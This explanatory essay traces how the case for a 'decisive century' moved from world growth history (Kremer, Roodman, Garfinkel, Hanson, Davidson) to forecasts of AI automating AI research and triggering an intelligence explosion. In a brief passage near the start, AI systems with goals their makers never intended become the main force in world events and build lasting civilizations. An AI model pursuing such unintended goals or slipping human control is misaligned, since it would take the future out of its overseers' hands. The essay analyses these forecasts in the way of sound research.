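# How automated AI research replaced growth history in the case for a decisive century

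## What does it mean to call this century decisive?

The decisive-century claim is that events of the twenty-first century will shape humanity's long-term future more than those of any other century. Writers also call it the "most important century" or "pivotal century" claim. Its best-known advocate is Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell and of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation now called Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky set out the claim in 2021 in a series of posts on his blog, Cold Takes, and expected advanced AI to make the century decisive.

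Part of the case for a decisive century was that world economic growth has sped up over thousands of years and could do so again. Since 2023, advocates have put more weight on a different argument, in which AI systems take over AI research and each generation speeds up the development of the next.

### Transformation and permanence

Karnofsky's thesis makes two claims, which he said had only "a good chance" of being true. The first is that during this century people will develop technologies after which humans in their present form are no longer "the main force in world events", and that this is the last chance to shape how that change happens. The second is that whatever becomes the main force, perhaps digital people (minds running as software) or AI systems with goals their makers never intended, will build highly stable civilizations that fill the galaxy for billions of years, and that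 how the transition goes could shape those civilizations. Karnofsky thought it very unclear whether the result would be good or bad.

In a companion post on Cold Takes, *Some additional detail on what I mean by "most important century"*, Karnofsky gave separate odds for the two claims, assuming that something like PASTA is developed this century. PASTA is his term for a "process for automating scientific and technological advancement". *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* defines it as AI that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. On that assumption, he gave at least a 50% chance that this century is the most important ever for humans, because of the transformation PASTA would bring, and at least a 25% chance that it is the most important for all intelligent life in the galaxy, because values and institutions set now would persist.

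Karnofsky forecast the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, as the Industrial Revolution did. He put the chance at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100. Multiplying through gives at least one in three for the transformation and one in six for the permanent outcome. Karnofsky did not do this calculation, which uses his odds for transformative AI even though PASTA is only one kind, and he asked readers not to take the odds as precise. The results still show roughly how large his claim was. The possibility was serious enough to act on, but on his own numbers the permanent outcome probably would not happen.

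Every earlier century shaped the future too, and without the Scientific Revolution there would be no AI, so it is not obvious what makes a century "decisive". Karnofsky's answer was that the effects of those earlier actions were chaotic and unpredictable compared with the effects of actions taken close to the transition. For him, then, a decisive century is one whose inhabitants can direct their influence on the future. That is a more demanding standard than importance, and he did not claim that people now meet it. In his summary of the series, Cold Takes' *The "most important century" blog post series*, he conceded that many possible actions might make things better or worse, and that it is hard to say which. If that stays true, people alive now have a great deal of influence but little idea how to use it well.

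The ranking of centuries matters less than the name suggests. Karnofsky pointed out that if the world keeps speeding up, a digital person in 2080 might claim to live in the most important decade, and that the first bacteria could have claimed the most important five billion years. They could all be right. He chose the phrase "most important century" as a wake-up call, and said he would still think the general idea correct if something more remarkable happened five billion years from now. Others took the ranking more seriously. For example, the careers charity 80,000 Hours ended its summary, *This could be the most important century*, by pointing readers to the philosopher William MacAskill's reasons for doubting that the present is the most influential time in history.

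A transformation need not be permanent. Suppose AI systems run most of the world economy by 2060, but laws, values and holders of power keep changing every few decades, as they always have. The twenty-first century would be very eventful, but people in the twenty-third could undo its changes. The case for a decisive century therefore also depends on lock-in, a state in which institutions, values or holders of power become very hard to change for a very long time. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky listed his treatment of lock-in among the weakest parts of the series and called it "pretty hand-wavy".

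### What each kind of evidence supports

Growth history, meaning estimates of world output and population over thousands of years, is a reason to expect a very fast transformation. So is automated AI research, in which AI systems do some or all of the work of AI researchers and engineers. But neither is evidence about whether the transformation will be permanent or how long the resulting society will last.

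In 2021 Karnofsky used growth history as evidence that a feedback loop between resources and ideas could run, and AI as the means of restarting it. His summary of the series describes a loop that he thought had driven most of economic history: more resources fed more people, more people had more ideas, and more ideas produced more resources. The loop broke a couple of hundred years ago because richer societies stopped turning extra resources into extra people. PASTA would restore it by turning resources into AI systems that have ideas.

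The arguments are independent, though, which makes them rivals. A reader who distrusts every estimate of output in 5000 BCE can still believe that AI systems will get good at improving AI. Another might expect AI research to run out of good ideas but still take the long record of acceleration as a sign that some other new technology will speed up growth.

Automated AI research is also narrower than PASTA, which covers all of science and technology. Karnofsky did consider the narrower version, writing that an explosion was especially likely if PASTA systems were as good as humans at finding better and cheaper ways to make more PASTA systems. But his argument did not depend on AI systems improving their own minds, which he said "might (or might not...)" happen, because AI that merely matched human scientists could cause explosive progress by sheer numbers. In the later argument, the acceleration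 starts with AI research.

### Exponential, super-exponential and hyperbolic growth

Both arguments concern growth that speeds up. Exponential growth is growth at a fixed percentage rate, which means the doubling time is also fixed. People often use the word to mean "very fast", but a quantity that always doubles in 100 years also grows exponentially. In super-exponential growth, the percentage rate itself keeps rising, so each doubling takes less time than the last. Hyperbolic growth is a kind of super-exponential growth in which the rate rises with size along a power law, and the fitted curve reaches infinity at a finite date.

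Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and first doubles after 100 years, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before: 50 years, then 25, then 12.5. The total time, 100 + 50 + 25 + 12.5 and so on, stays below 200 years however many terms one adds, so infinitely many doublings fit in before year 200.

In a gentler pattern, the second doubling takes a half of 100 years, the third takes a third, the fourth takes a quarter, and so on. These doublings also keep getting faster, but their total length grows without limit, so the quantity never becomes infinite. The table gives the year in which each pattern reaches a given size.

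| Size (start = 1) | Exponential: every doubling takes 100 years | Super-exponential, never infinite: 100, 50, 33, 25... years | Hyperbolic: 100, 50, 25, 12.5... years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 200 | 150 | 150 |
| 8 | 300 | 183 | 175 |
| 32 | 500 | 228 | 193.75 |
| 1,024 | 1,000 | 293 | 199.8 |
| about 1 million | 2,000 | 360 | 199.9998 |

Modellers often write the speed of growth as dA/dt = kA^p, where A is the size of the thing, k is a constant and p is a power. Growth is exponential when p is 1 and hyperbolic when p is above 1. The halving example has p = 2 and k = 1/200, which solves to A = 200/(200 − t). Its growth rate doubles each time its size doubles, from 0.5% a year at size 1 to 1% at size 2 and 2% at size 4.

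That equation allows nothing between exponential growth and growth that hits infinity, but Toby Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this gap comes from the choice of equation. If the speed of growth is proportional to A log A instead of a power of A, growth is super-exponential but never reaches infinity, much like the middle pattern in the table. Evidence that AI progress will accelerate therefore does not by itself establish that it is heading for a vertical line.

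Nothing real becomes infinite, so a curve that reaches infinity on some date must stop describing its subject before then. Ord doubts that anyone working on such models believes otherwise. He compares them to models in physics, where an infinity is a useful sign that some process the model leaves out must take over. Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, similarly read infinite growth as shorthand for the fastest growth possible before hitting the limits.

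*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) describes one such forecast. In 1960, the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to world population since the birth of Jesus, and the curve reached infinity in 2026. The forecast soon went off track. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had fallen by half by the time Roodman wrote.

A hyperbolic curve can be useful even though it must eventually fail. The important question is how much growth occurs before it does. In the right-hand column of the table, a curve that fails at 32 times the starting size and one that fails at a million times differ only in the last seven years before the projected date of infinity, and that date is almost the same for both. But a world whose output, or stock of AI researchers, grows 32-fold is very different from one where it grows a million-fold, and we can distinguish them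 only by the size at which growth slows.

### What AI research consists of

The newer argument is about automating AI research, which *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides into four activities. Researchers come up with ideas and decide which to pursue, such as whether a new technique might improve a model or why a model behaves oddly. They design experiments, which mostly means writing and debugging code and collecting or generating data. They run the experiments, which is simple for small ones but tricky when the work is spread over many machines that someone has to watch for signs of failure. Then they analyse the results, which suggest new ideas.

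The largest experiments are training runs. A modern AI model is an enormous set of numbers, and training adjusts those numbers on large amounts of data until the model performs well. A run for a leading model can take three months or more. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the field, estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion in 2024 on computing for research and development, but only about $500 million of that on the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for trial experiments, synthetic data, basic research and similar work. This estimate covers one company in one year, but if it is even roughly typical, most of the computing in AI research is used to find out what works.

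AI can automate any of these steps, partly or fully. A company might use AI only to suggest hypotheses, or it might automate all of its research by having AI systems choose the ideas, write the code, run the experiments and interpret the results. Much of the later argument depends on how much of the work AI does, because any step that still needs a human can delay the rest.

### Better software and more chips

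AI improves in two broad ways. Companies can get more or better compute, the hardware used to train and run AI systems and to test research ideas, or they can get more out of the compute they have. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) count as software progress any improvement in the data, algorithms, code and processes of AI research, including better training data and better-run research teams. If researchers find a training method that reaches the same ability with half the computation, the effect for that purpose is the same as doubling the company's chips.

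Hardware and software improvements differ most in speed. More chips require factories, data centres and power supplies, which take years to build, whereas a better model can start work on the next one almost at once. Writers who expect a sudden acceleration therefore tend to focus on a software feedback loop, in which better AI software does more AI research, which produces better AI software, on roughly the same chips. If the loop were strong enough, it could cause an intelligence explosion, compressing years of AI progress into months or less. The loop would still depend on hardware, because the experiments that test new software run on chips.

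Growth history covers the whole human economy over some twelve thousand years, most of them badly recorded. A software feedback loop would run inside a few companies over months or years, and the people best placed to measure it work at those companies. How does the case for a decisive century change when the reason to expect a transformation is a forecast about what AI systems will do for AI research, rather than the long record of human growth?

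## Did the history of world growth show that an acceleration was coming?

Everyone in this debate agrees that world output grew much faster in the twentieth century than it had in 1500. They disagree about whether growth had been speeding up for ten thousand years or had stayed slow and erratic until one great change around the Industrial Revolution. They also disagree about how to interpret recent decades, since the acceleration has stopped, perhaps for good. The older case for a decisive century needed a long trend of acceleration that would continue.

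### More people, more ideas, more output

The best-known explanation of why growth might speed up for so long comes from the economist Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), which combined two assumptions. The first is that each person is equally likely to invent something useful, however many other people there are. Any number of people can use an idea at once, unlike a plough, so twice as many inventors improve technology twice as fast for everyone. The second, from Thomas Malthus, is that technology limits population. When farming improves, population grows until income per person falls back to its old level.

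Let N be population and A the level of technology, and suppose the amount of land is fixed. Kremer's output equation is then A × N^α, where α is below 1 because extra workers on the same land add less and less. Income per person is A × N^(α−1), which falls as N rises. If population always adjusts until income is back at subsistence, N must grow 1/(1−α) times as fast as A. Kremer thought one-third a generous figure for 1−α, and at that value a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people. The first assumption makes the growth rate of A equal to gN, where g is research productivity per person. Together they give:

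growth rate of N = gN / (1−α)

The growth rate is therefore proportional to population. The number of people added each year is this rate times N, so it is proportional to N². This is hyperbolic growth with a power of 2, as in the earlier halving example. A population that starts at N₀ reaches infinity after (1−α)/(gN₀) years.

The loop works at the scale of the whole world because ideas cross borders. The model therefore does not imply that the most populous countries grow fastest. Belgium, for example, is rich mainly because it uses other people's inventions.

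Kremer tested the equation on 37 estimates of world population, the earliest for one million BC. He found that each additional billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more annual growth. For the 1.81 billion people alive in 1920, the fitted line gives growth of 0.95% a year, and actual growth over the next decade was 0.92% a year. Starting from the 3.02 billion people alive in 1960, the same line implies an infinite population in about 2023. That is close to 2026, the date that von Foerster, Mora and Amiot found in *Doomsday* (1960) by fitting a curve without any economic theory.

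A second test compared regions' population densities instead of growth rates. Around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island off from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have become more densely populated. The table compares population densities in about 1500 with those Kremer calculated from a model he had set to match the Old World.

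| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km², about 1500 | Kremer's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0068 | 0 (inhabitants died out) | not calculated |

The four regions ranked in the same order by technology as by land area. The Americas had cities and calendars, Australia had hunter-gatherers, and Tasmania lacked the boomerang. Chance would produce that order one time in 24. But the model's figure for the Americas is more than six times too low, and there are other explanations for the ranking. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, noted that Eurasia seems to have started with a better supply of plants and animals to domesticate. That advantage could have put it ahead regardless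 of how many inventors it had.

### Roodman's projection

Roodman, whose work Karnofsky relied on, studied gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year. He thought it was a better guide than population to the capacity to innovate. His series runs from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to $73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars. The first figure is 4 million people times $400 a year each, an estimate of bare subsistence. Most people lived barely above subsistence until 1800, so the earlier GWP figures are largely population estimates converted into dollars, with the same weaknesses.

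In Roodman's equation, the growth rate is proportional to Y^B, where Y is gross world product. Kremer's pattern has a B of 1, and any value above 0 makes growth hyperbolic. In a reply to a critic, Roodman put B at about 0.55, so an economy ten times as large grows about three and a half times as fast.

A smooth curve can't represent events like the Black Death or the fall of Rome, so Roodman added random shocks, each of which affects all later growth, and simulated 10,000 histories starting in 10,000 BCE. By his calculation, half of such histories explode by 1527. In a separate batch of twenty, one exploded by 3000 BCE and others had not exploded by 5000 CE. When he started from output in 2019 instead, the median date of explosion was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way, and the chance that output would never explode was 1 in 10^69.

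The range allows for random shocks and imprecise estimates of the parameters, but all of these numbers assume that the equation is right. Roodman called the model the best statistical representation of world economic history he had seen, though he joked that this counted for little.

He also tested whether the equation could have forecast each part of the record from the earlier data. For example, he fitted it to data up to 1700 and simulated the years to 1820. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. The next two data points, 1870 and 1913, were also above the 90th percentile of their own forecasts, while all four since 1990 were on the low side of theirs. If the model were right, its errors would be random. But growth was faster than the model predicted throughout the nineteenth century and has been slower in recent decades, which suggests that something changed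 both times.

Roodman thought the projection was more than curve-fitting, because he could derive similar behaviour from ordinary growth theory. In Robert Solow's standard model, growth does not explode because technology improves at a fixed rate that nothing in the economy affects. Roodman instead let societies invest part of their output in technology, as they do in factories and schooling. In his example, an economy starts with one unit of each input and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, investment doubles labour, capital and skills, which doubles output, and also doubles technology, which doubles output again, to 4. With four times as much to invest, the next generation triples every input, so output rises ninefold, to 36, compared with fourfold in the first generation.

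Models of this kind are unstable and can produce collapse as well as explosive growth. When Roodman added natural resources that economic activity uses up, the simulated economy exploded and then crashed. He did not take that literally either, since people respond to shortages in reality but not in the model. He concluded that we should treat predictions of infinity as "stimulants to our imaginations" and as evidence that the human economy tends towards instability. He thought a wide range of futures was credible. If the old pattern did continue, he thought AI was the most likely route to another explosion, but he did not forecast one for 2047.

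### Why today's growth must end

In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky used Roodman's projection as one of two arguments. The other does not rely on ancient data. If the world economy grows by 2% a year, it doubles about every 35 years. In 8,200 years it would double 234 times, growing by a factor of about 3 × 10^70. Our galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's world economy. This assumes that value depends on the amount of matter. Karnofsky could imagine technology that removed that limit, but he would not have bet on it.

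The calculation makes a strong case that growth at today's rate is temporary. Farming societies have already existed for longer than the 8,200 years that 2% growth could last. But the calculation doesn't show that growth will speed up before it ends. Growth could decline gradually to zero over the next three centuries, or even the next fifty, and never come near the limit. Karnofsky listed three possible futures: stagnation, explosion and collapse. He thought explosion was more likely than stagnation because the long-run chart showed growth accelerating, so this judgment relied on growth history in a way that the count of atoms did not.

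Karnofsky inferred from the limit on growth only that this century will probably be one of the eighty or so fastest-growing of all time, since growth this fast cannot last for more than about 82 centuries. For this century to be the fastest by far, growth has to speed up, which would bring the limit closer. An economy that doubled every year would reach it within about 250 years, and one that doubled every month would reach it within 20.

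### Davidson's three arguments

Tom Davidson, Roodman's colleague at Open Philanthropy, asked whether gross world product could grow by more than 30% a year at some point before 2100. That is roughly ten times the recent rate, and it would double the economy about every two years and eight months. Davidson gave three reasons why sufficiently advanced AI could cause such growth.

One is the argument that Karnofsky also used: AI systems could take the place of people in the loop between people and ideas.

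Another argument for explosive growth comes from models that economists built to explain the steady growth of the past century. Those models contain a loop too, in which more output pays for more machines and more machines produce more output, but each extra machine adds less than the one before. A second laptop helps a worker much less than the first, and a tenth hardly at all. If AI could do the worker's job too, extra machines would keep adding to output. Davidson found that most such models then give explosive growth, without relying on claims about the distant past.

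The last argument is from ignorance. Even if we trust no theory of why growth sped up or why it later levelled off, we still know that the growth rate has risen a great deal before. Davidson thought 120 years of steady growth was too short a period to rule out another rise.

Only the first argument, the argument from ignorance, relies on ancient data, and only partly. It is stronger if growth has sped up many times, but it still works if growth sped up just once, around the Industrial Revolution. The argument about machines and workers would be unaffected even if every population estimate before 1500 were wrong. Its weakness is that it assumes AI can do nearly all human work.

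Davidson also tested how much Roodman's projection depends on its oldest figures by refitting the equation to series that began at various dates from 2000 BCE to 1800 CE. Every version predicted an eventual explosion in growth, though later starting dates delayed it, and the chance of explosive growth by 2100 stayed above one half as long as the data began in 1300 or earlier. This agreement supports the projection less than it seems to because the equation, as Davidson pointed out, predicts an eventual explosion for any series in which growth rises on average. The early figures barely affect the forecast, but they are the reason to believe that growth has followed this equation for thousands of years.

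Models of this type also fit recent growth poorly. They typically imply that the world economy should already be growing at about 7% a year, but it had grown at about 3.5% over the previous twenty years. Davidson built a version that started from the actual rate, which delayed the predicted explosion by about 40 years.

Davidson put the probability of explosive growth this century above 10%. He thought there was a more than 30% chance that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time, and a more than one in three chance that explosive growth would follow if it did. An appendix to his report puts the overall probability at about 30%. He also thought stagnation was highly plausible, because slower population growth should mean slower growth in the number of researchers. Economists were far more confident in steady growth. In the most comprehensive survey Davidson could find, their average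 forecast for growth per person to 2100 was 2.1% a year, and every one of them thought it at least 90% likely that the average would stay below 5%. But the survey had shown them growth rates only for the twentieth century and did not mention AI.

### How good are the early figures?

Ben Garfinkel made the most detailed attack on the historical pattern in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). He examined the claim that growth rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century, and found very little support for it. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for the whole period from 10,000 BC to 400 BC come from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Garfinkel also looked at archaeological datasets that he believed economists had not used before, and thought the better-grounded evidence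 was, if anything, mildly at odds with steady acceleration.

Small errors in the population estimates are enough to remove the pattern. Kremer's figures give average population growth of 0.037% a year from 10,000 BC to the year 1 and 0.073% a year from then to 1600, so the growth rate appears to double. Both averages depend on the population in the year 1, which Kremer puts at 170 million. The table below shows both averages for higher estimates of that population.

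| Population in the year 1 | Growth per year, 10,000 BC to year 1 | Growth per year, year 1 to 1600 |
|---|---|---|
| 170 million (Kremer's figure) | 0.037% | 0.073% |
| 255 million (1.5 times as many) | 0.042% | 0.047% |
| 340 million (twice as many) | 0.044% | 0.029% |

The acceleration almost vanishes if the true figure was 50% larger, and becomes a slowdown if it was twice as large. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who disagreed with much of Garfinkel's argument, made the same point in the discussion under Garfinkel's post, calling an error of a factor of two or more in the estimate for the year 1 "super plausible".

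Kremer had anticipated some of this. He argued that random errors would hide the pattern rather than create it. If an estimate is too low, population looks small and the growth that follows looks fast, which is the opposite of what his model implies. He also found the pattern in three other sets of population estimates. These replies address random errors, but they don't help much if several sets of estimates share the same guesses, or if the estimates for thousands of years depend on a single guess. Kremer also considered that historians might have built a theory into their numbers, but he thought the theory implicit in his main source was unlike his own.

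Garfinkel also had doubts about the mechanism. When he used more recent data to estimate an important parameter of Kremer's model, the estimate no longer clearly implied hyperbolic growth. Based on some reading on the history of agriculture, he also thought the model probably exaggerated how much innovation had driven growth before modern times.

Roodman's main objection was that Garfinkel had tested too narrow a claim. Garfinkel mostly asked whether growth rises in proportion to size, which means a B of 1. But growth still accelerates towards infinity if B is 0.55, so evidence against Kremer's exact version leaves most of the question open. Roodman also complained that almost nobody in the field except Kremer had specified what random errors their model allowed, which makes it hard to say that one curve fits better than another. But he conceded that, with such bad data, sophisticated statistics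 might add little to informal argument.

Garfinkel's case is stronger for the centuries before 1500. He concluded that we know little about premodern growth rates, not that they were constant. That is enough to weaken the argument from growth history, because a straight line through ten thousand years of data is good evidence only if the data points were measured.

### A steady climb or a few jumps

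Growth may have jumped from one steady rate to another rather than accelerating smoothly. The economist Robin Hanson proposed this in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, a 1998 working paper that he revised in 2000. He described world output since two million BC as a succession of three "modes", each with a fixed doubling time. Output doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming. The underlying doubling time for industry was 6.3 years, though Hanson thought the world was still slowly moving to that rate. His curve missed the data by 1.7% on average, compared with 10% for the best hyperbolic curve, which reached infinity in 2004.

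Hanson took this reading as a reason to expect another acceleration. Each growth mode had been roughly 150 to 250 times as fast as the one before. If another arrived and the ratio held, the economy would double every one to two and a half weeks.

Very little evidence supports that number. Human history has two transitions, from hunting to farming and from farming to industry, and Hanson added the evolution of larger animal brains as a third comparison. The evidence for the timing is even weaker. If industry lasted for as many doublings as the earlier human modes, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Other ways of counting gave dates between 2067 and 2120. Hanson's forecast of growth in the industrial era has also been too high. His formula has output doubling every twelve or thirteen years at the midpoint of the transition, which he put at 2020, but by Roodman's figures the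 doubling that ended in 2019 took nineteen years.

Christiano thought the case for separate modes was no better than the case for continuous acceleration. A model with three modes has many more adjustable parameters, so it ought to fit better even if it is wrong. In the period with the best data, since 1500, the growth rate kept rising rather than jumping from one fixed level to another, and he thought three exponentials fitted that pattern "terribly". In his view, discarding the doubtful figures for the years 1 to 1500 removed only one piece of the evidence for continuous acceleration.

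But one slow, unrepeated change would also produce a rise between 1500 and the twentieth century. Garfinkel thought such a one-off transition fit the evidence at least as well. Among the alternatives to hyperbolic growth, he thought the most likely was that growth had been messy in each earlier era, with a rough limit on how fast it could go. Roodman, whose projection had been the main evidence for a coming acceleration, conceded that growth might have sped up in episodes and put "significant weight" on the possibility that all of them are over.

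### Why the acceleration stopped

The growth figures for the last 150 years are much better than those for 5000 BCE, and they show no acceleration in the richest countries. Economists call these countries the frontier because they have the most advanced technology and cannot grow by copying others. Output per person in the United States has grown by about 1.8% a year since 1870. Davidson found clear acceleration in the United States, England and France in data starting in 1700 or 1800, but very little sign of it after about 1900.

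World output kept accelerating for longer than frontier output because poorer countries were catching up. This makes the world figures a misleading guide to the future. A country can adopt existing technology very quickly, but once it has caught up, it can grow only as fast as the frontier. Davidson judged that the slowdown was two to three times as large at the frontier as in the world total. The frontier slowdown was especially striking because rich countries had been spending a growing share of their income on research.

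Davidson also reported tests by the economist William Nordhaus, who looked for early signs of explosive growth in American data up to 2014. Five of the seven tests showed no movement towards it. The other two showed movement so slow that explosive growth would not arrive until around 2100 if the trend continued.

The leading explanation, which Karnofsky gave, is that richer societies stopped turning extra output into extra people. Economists call this change the demographic transition, and Davidson dates it to about 1880 in developed countries.

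Kremer's full model already included an end to the acceleration. In the simple version, population adjusts at once to any improvement in technology, so nobody gets richer. In the full version, population takes time to adjust. As population grows, there are more inventors, and technology starts to improve faster than population can grow, so incomes rise. At first higher incomes mean more surviving children, but above a certain income people choose to have fewer, which slows population growth and ends the acceleration. Kremer noted that without this fall in fertility his equations would give an infinite population in finite time.

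Von Foerster's curve included no such change, and its date has now passed. By the end of 2025, the curve had world population doubling every six months, according to Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*. Actual population stayed close to the curve until the 1990s. The biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. Cohen added that the original paper gave a margin of five and a half years either way. *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (Rocha, 2026) argues that von Foerster never expected the explosion and thought some social, biological or ecological limit would intervene. Even so, the episode is a fair warning about Roodman's 2047. The hyperbolic curve fitted nearly two thousand years of estimates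 and then three more decades of good data, but failed because people changed their behaviour in a way the equation left out.

Davidson uses the demographic transition to defend the theory. If the loop in which more output produces more people broke around 1880, the theory implies the steady growth seen since then. But then we can't project the old curve forward to 2047, because it describes a world in which the loop still operates. Davidson accepted this, and wrote that we should not trust such models unless AI systems arrive that can replace human workers. So we can't conclude from history that an acceleration is coming, and can at most infer what to expect if something restores the loop.

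The loop may also have broken for another reason, such as new ideas becoming much harder to find during the twentieth century. Davidson thought this less likely because, in the models he examined, growth would have kept accelerating despite the rising difficulty of research if population had kept responding to output. But this argument relies on the same family of models whose account of history is in question, and he accepted that it was reasonable to be unsure.

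### If the historical pattern fails

Karnofsky followed this debate. In *A note on historical economic growth*, published on Cold Takes, he wrote that his best guess was still that the data fitted accelerating growth reasonably well, though ambiguously, and that he was "far from confident". If Garfinkel turned out to be right and better data ruled the pattern out, Karnofsky thought his other conclusions would still look about right, though the arguments for them would be somewhat weaker.

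One of his two main reasons was that Roodman's extrapolation would need a replacement, and the obvious candidate was Hanson's, which also implies a dramatic acceleration within about a century. Karnofsky admitted that there was no strong reason to expect growth modes to follow any particular pattern, and called Hanson's forecast a best guess at what would happen if they did. That is a weak basis for expecting the change this century, because we cannot tell from two or three transitions over two million years whether the next is due in 2070 or 3070. If Garfinkel's one-off reading is right, there is even less to extrapolate from. This leaves Davidson's weaker point that anyone who wants to rule out another jump has to explain why growth jumped before but cannot do so again.

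The other reason is more important. Karnofsky had used history mainly to support the theory that growth would accelerate if technology could do the work of human minds. Most mainstream growth models imply this once their inputs include machines that replace people, regardless of how the economy grew in ancient times. Without the historical fit, the theory would lose its best real-world example, but its logic would still hold. Most of the models assume full automation of both research and the production of goods, but Karnofsky wrote in a footnote that he thought automating research and development alone would be enough for explosive growth.

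## When did the case move from growth history to automated AI research?

Judging by the dates of the texts, the case moved from growth history to automated AI research between 2023 and 2025, though this was more a change of emphasis than a replacement. Writers had described AI that improves AI long before anyone argued for a decisive century, and some still cite the long record of growth.

### Two old arguments

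In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, in which he imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided people could keep it under control. His argument uses no economic data. He also thought that someone would probably build the machine before the end of the twentieth century, which did not happen.

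In a 2008 debate, Robin Hanson used growth history to argue against the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought a single AI system might improve itself so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world. Growth history led Hanson to expect another acceleration, but earlier growth modes had spread through whole economies. He expected the next one to do the same, and doubted that it would start inside one project.

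Karnofsky's 2021 series used both arguments, with AI as the most likely cause of the next acceleration. In a 2021 interview, *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, he said he thought many people would accept that humanity could build a stable, galaxy-spanning civilization if it had 100,000 years to do it. If technology could automate or copy what people do to move the economy forward, the 100,000 years might become ten, or one. He cited growth history as the reason to take such a speed-up seriously, saying that "a lot of our history is accelerating growth".

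Karnofsky expected people to find the whole picture too crazy to believe, so in the interview he also used charts of economic growth to show that the present is already a very strange time.

He also explained that Open Philanthropy had produced technical reports on these questions so that sceptics could examine the case. Its staff were basing very large decisions about money and talent on the hypothesis, but the reasoning existed only in conversations, on whiteboards and in private documents. Davidson's 2021 report on explosive growth came out of this effort. It seems, then, that the staff already expected AI to be transformative before they studied growth history, which was one of the ways they checked that belief and explained it to others.

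### Davidson's change of question in 2023

The clearest turning point is Davidson's next report, which Open Philanthropy published in 2023. In 2021 he had asked whether world output might grow by more than 30% a year. He now asked how long the "takeoff" would last, meaning the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them.

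Davidson considered measuring takeoff by economic growth, for example as the time annual growth takes to rise from 5% to 30%, but decided against it because AI's abilities might grow explosively while bottlenecks elsewhere delayed the effect on output or kept it small. World output, the subject of the 2021 report, became one of several results that the model calculated along the way.

The model treats AI progress as growth in "effective compute", which is the amount of computation in the largest training run multiplied by the quality of the software. Davidson's best guess was that full automation would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation, though anything from ten times to a hundred million times seemed plausible to him. He then estimated how quickly AI developers would cover that distance, adding one consideration at a time:

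| What the estimate includes | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Simple model, with humans doing all the research | about 8 years |
| Human investment in more detail, with more bottlenecks | about 12 years |
| AI also doing a growing share of the work | about 5 years |
| Median after varying all the uncertain inputs | about 3 years |

Letting AI do part of the work cuts the estimated takeoff from 12 years to 5. The model includes AI's contribution to chip design and the wider economy as well as to software, so this isn't yet a pure software feedback loop. When Davidson varied the inputs, a tenth of the runs gave a takeoff shorter than about ten months, and another tenth gave one longer than 12 years.

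None of these steps relies on estimates of ancient output, so the report no longer used growth history as evidence. Davidson did keep the economists' "semi-endogenous" growth models, in which research effort drives progress and each further improvement takes more effort than the last, but he applied them to software and chips instead of the whole economy.

Davidson (2023) wrote in a January post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, that he used to give more weight to an objection he associated with growth economists, that if AI could do 90% of tasks but not the last 10%, the rest would limit its impact. He now thought that AI able to do 90% of cognitive tasks would greatly speed up AI research and attract more investment, so it would soon be able to do the remaining 10%. The objection assumes that the share of tasks AI can do stays fixed for a while, but if AI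 helps to raise that share, the bottleneck might not last long.

For this to work, AI has to become useful in AI research early. Davidson expected that it would, because there is plenty of code to learn from and the work rarely involves handling physical objects. AI researchers also know their tasks well and face few obstacles, such as regulation, to using AI for them. In 80,000 Hours' *Tom Davidson on how quickly AI could transform the world*, he suggested that when AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks in the broader economy, it might already do 40% or 50% of those in AI research.

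### Shulman and Aschenbrenner

Davidson thanked Carl Shulman, a researcher and longtime adviser to Open Philanthropy, for introducing many of the report's core ideas. Shulman made the argument to a much larger audience in two interviews on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2023. He began with the feedback loop in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI. To judge whether the loop could outpace the growing difficulty of research, he compared how much computer chips had improved over several decades with how much the research workforce behind them had grown. He also considered how quickly robots could build more robots, and he started neither calculation from world output over thousands of years.

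Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He thought it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 AI systems would be able to do the job of an AI researcher. He argued that hundreds of millions of copies could then automate AI research and make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. Aschenbrenner quoted Good at the head of the chapter, and added to Good's argument a date and an estimate of how many AI researchers would be running.

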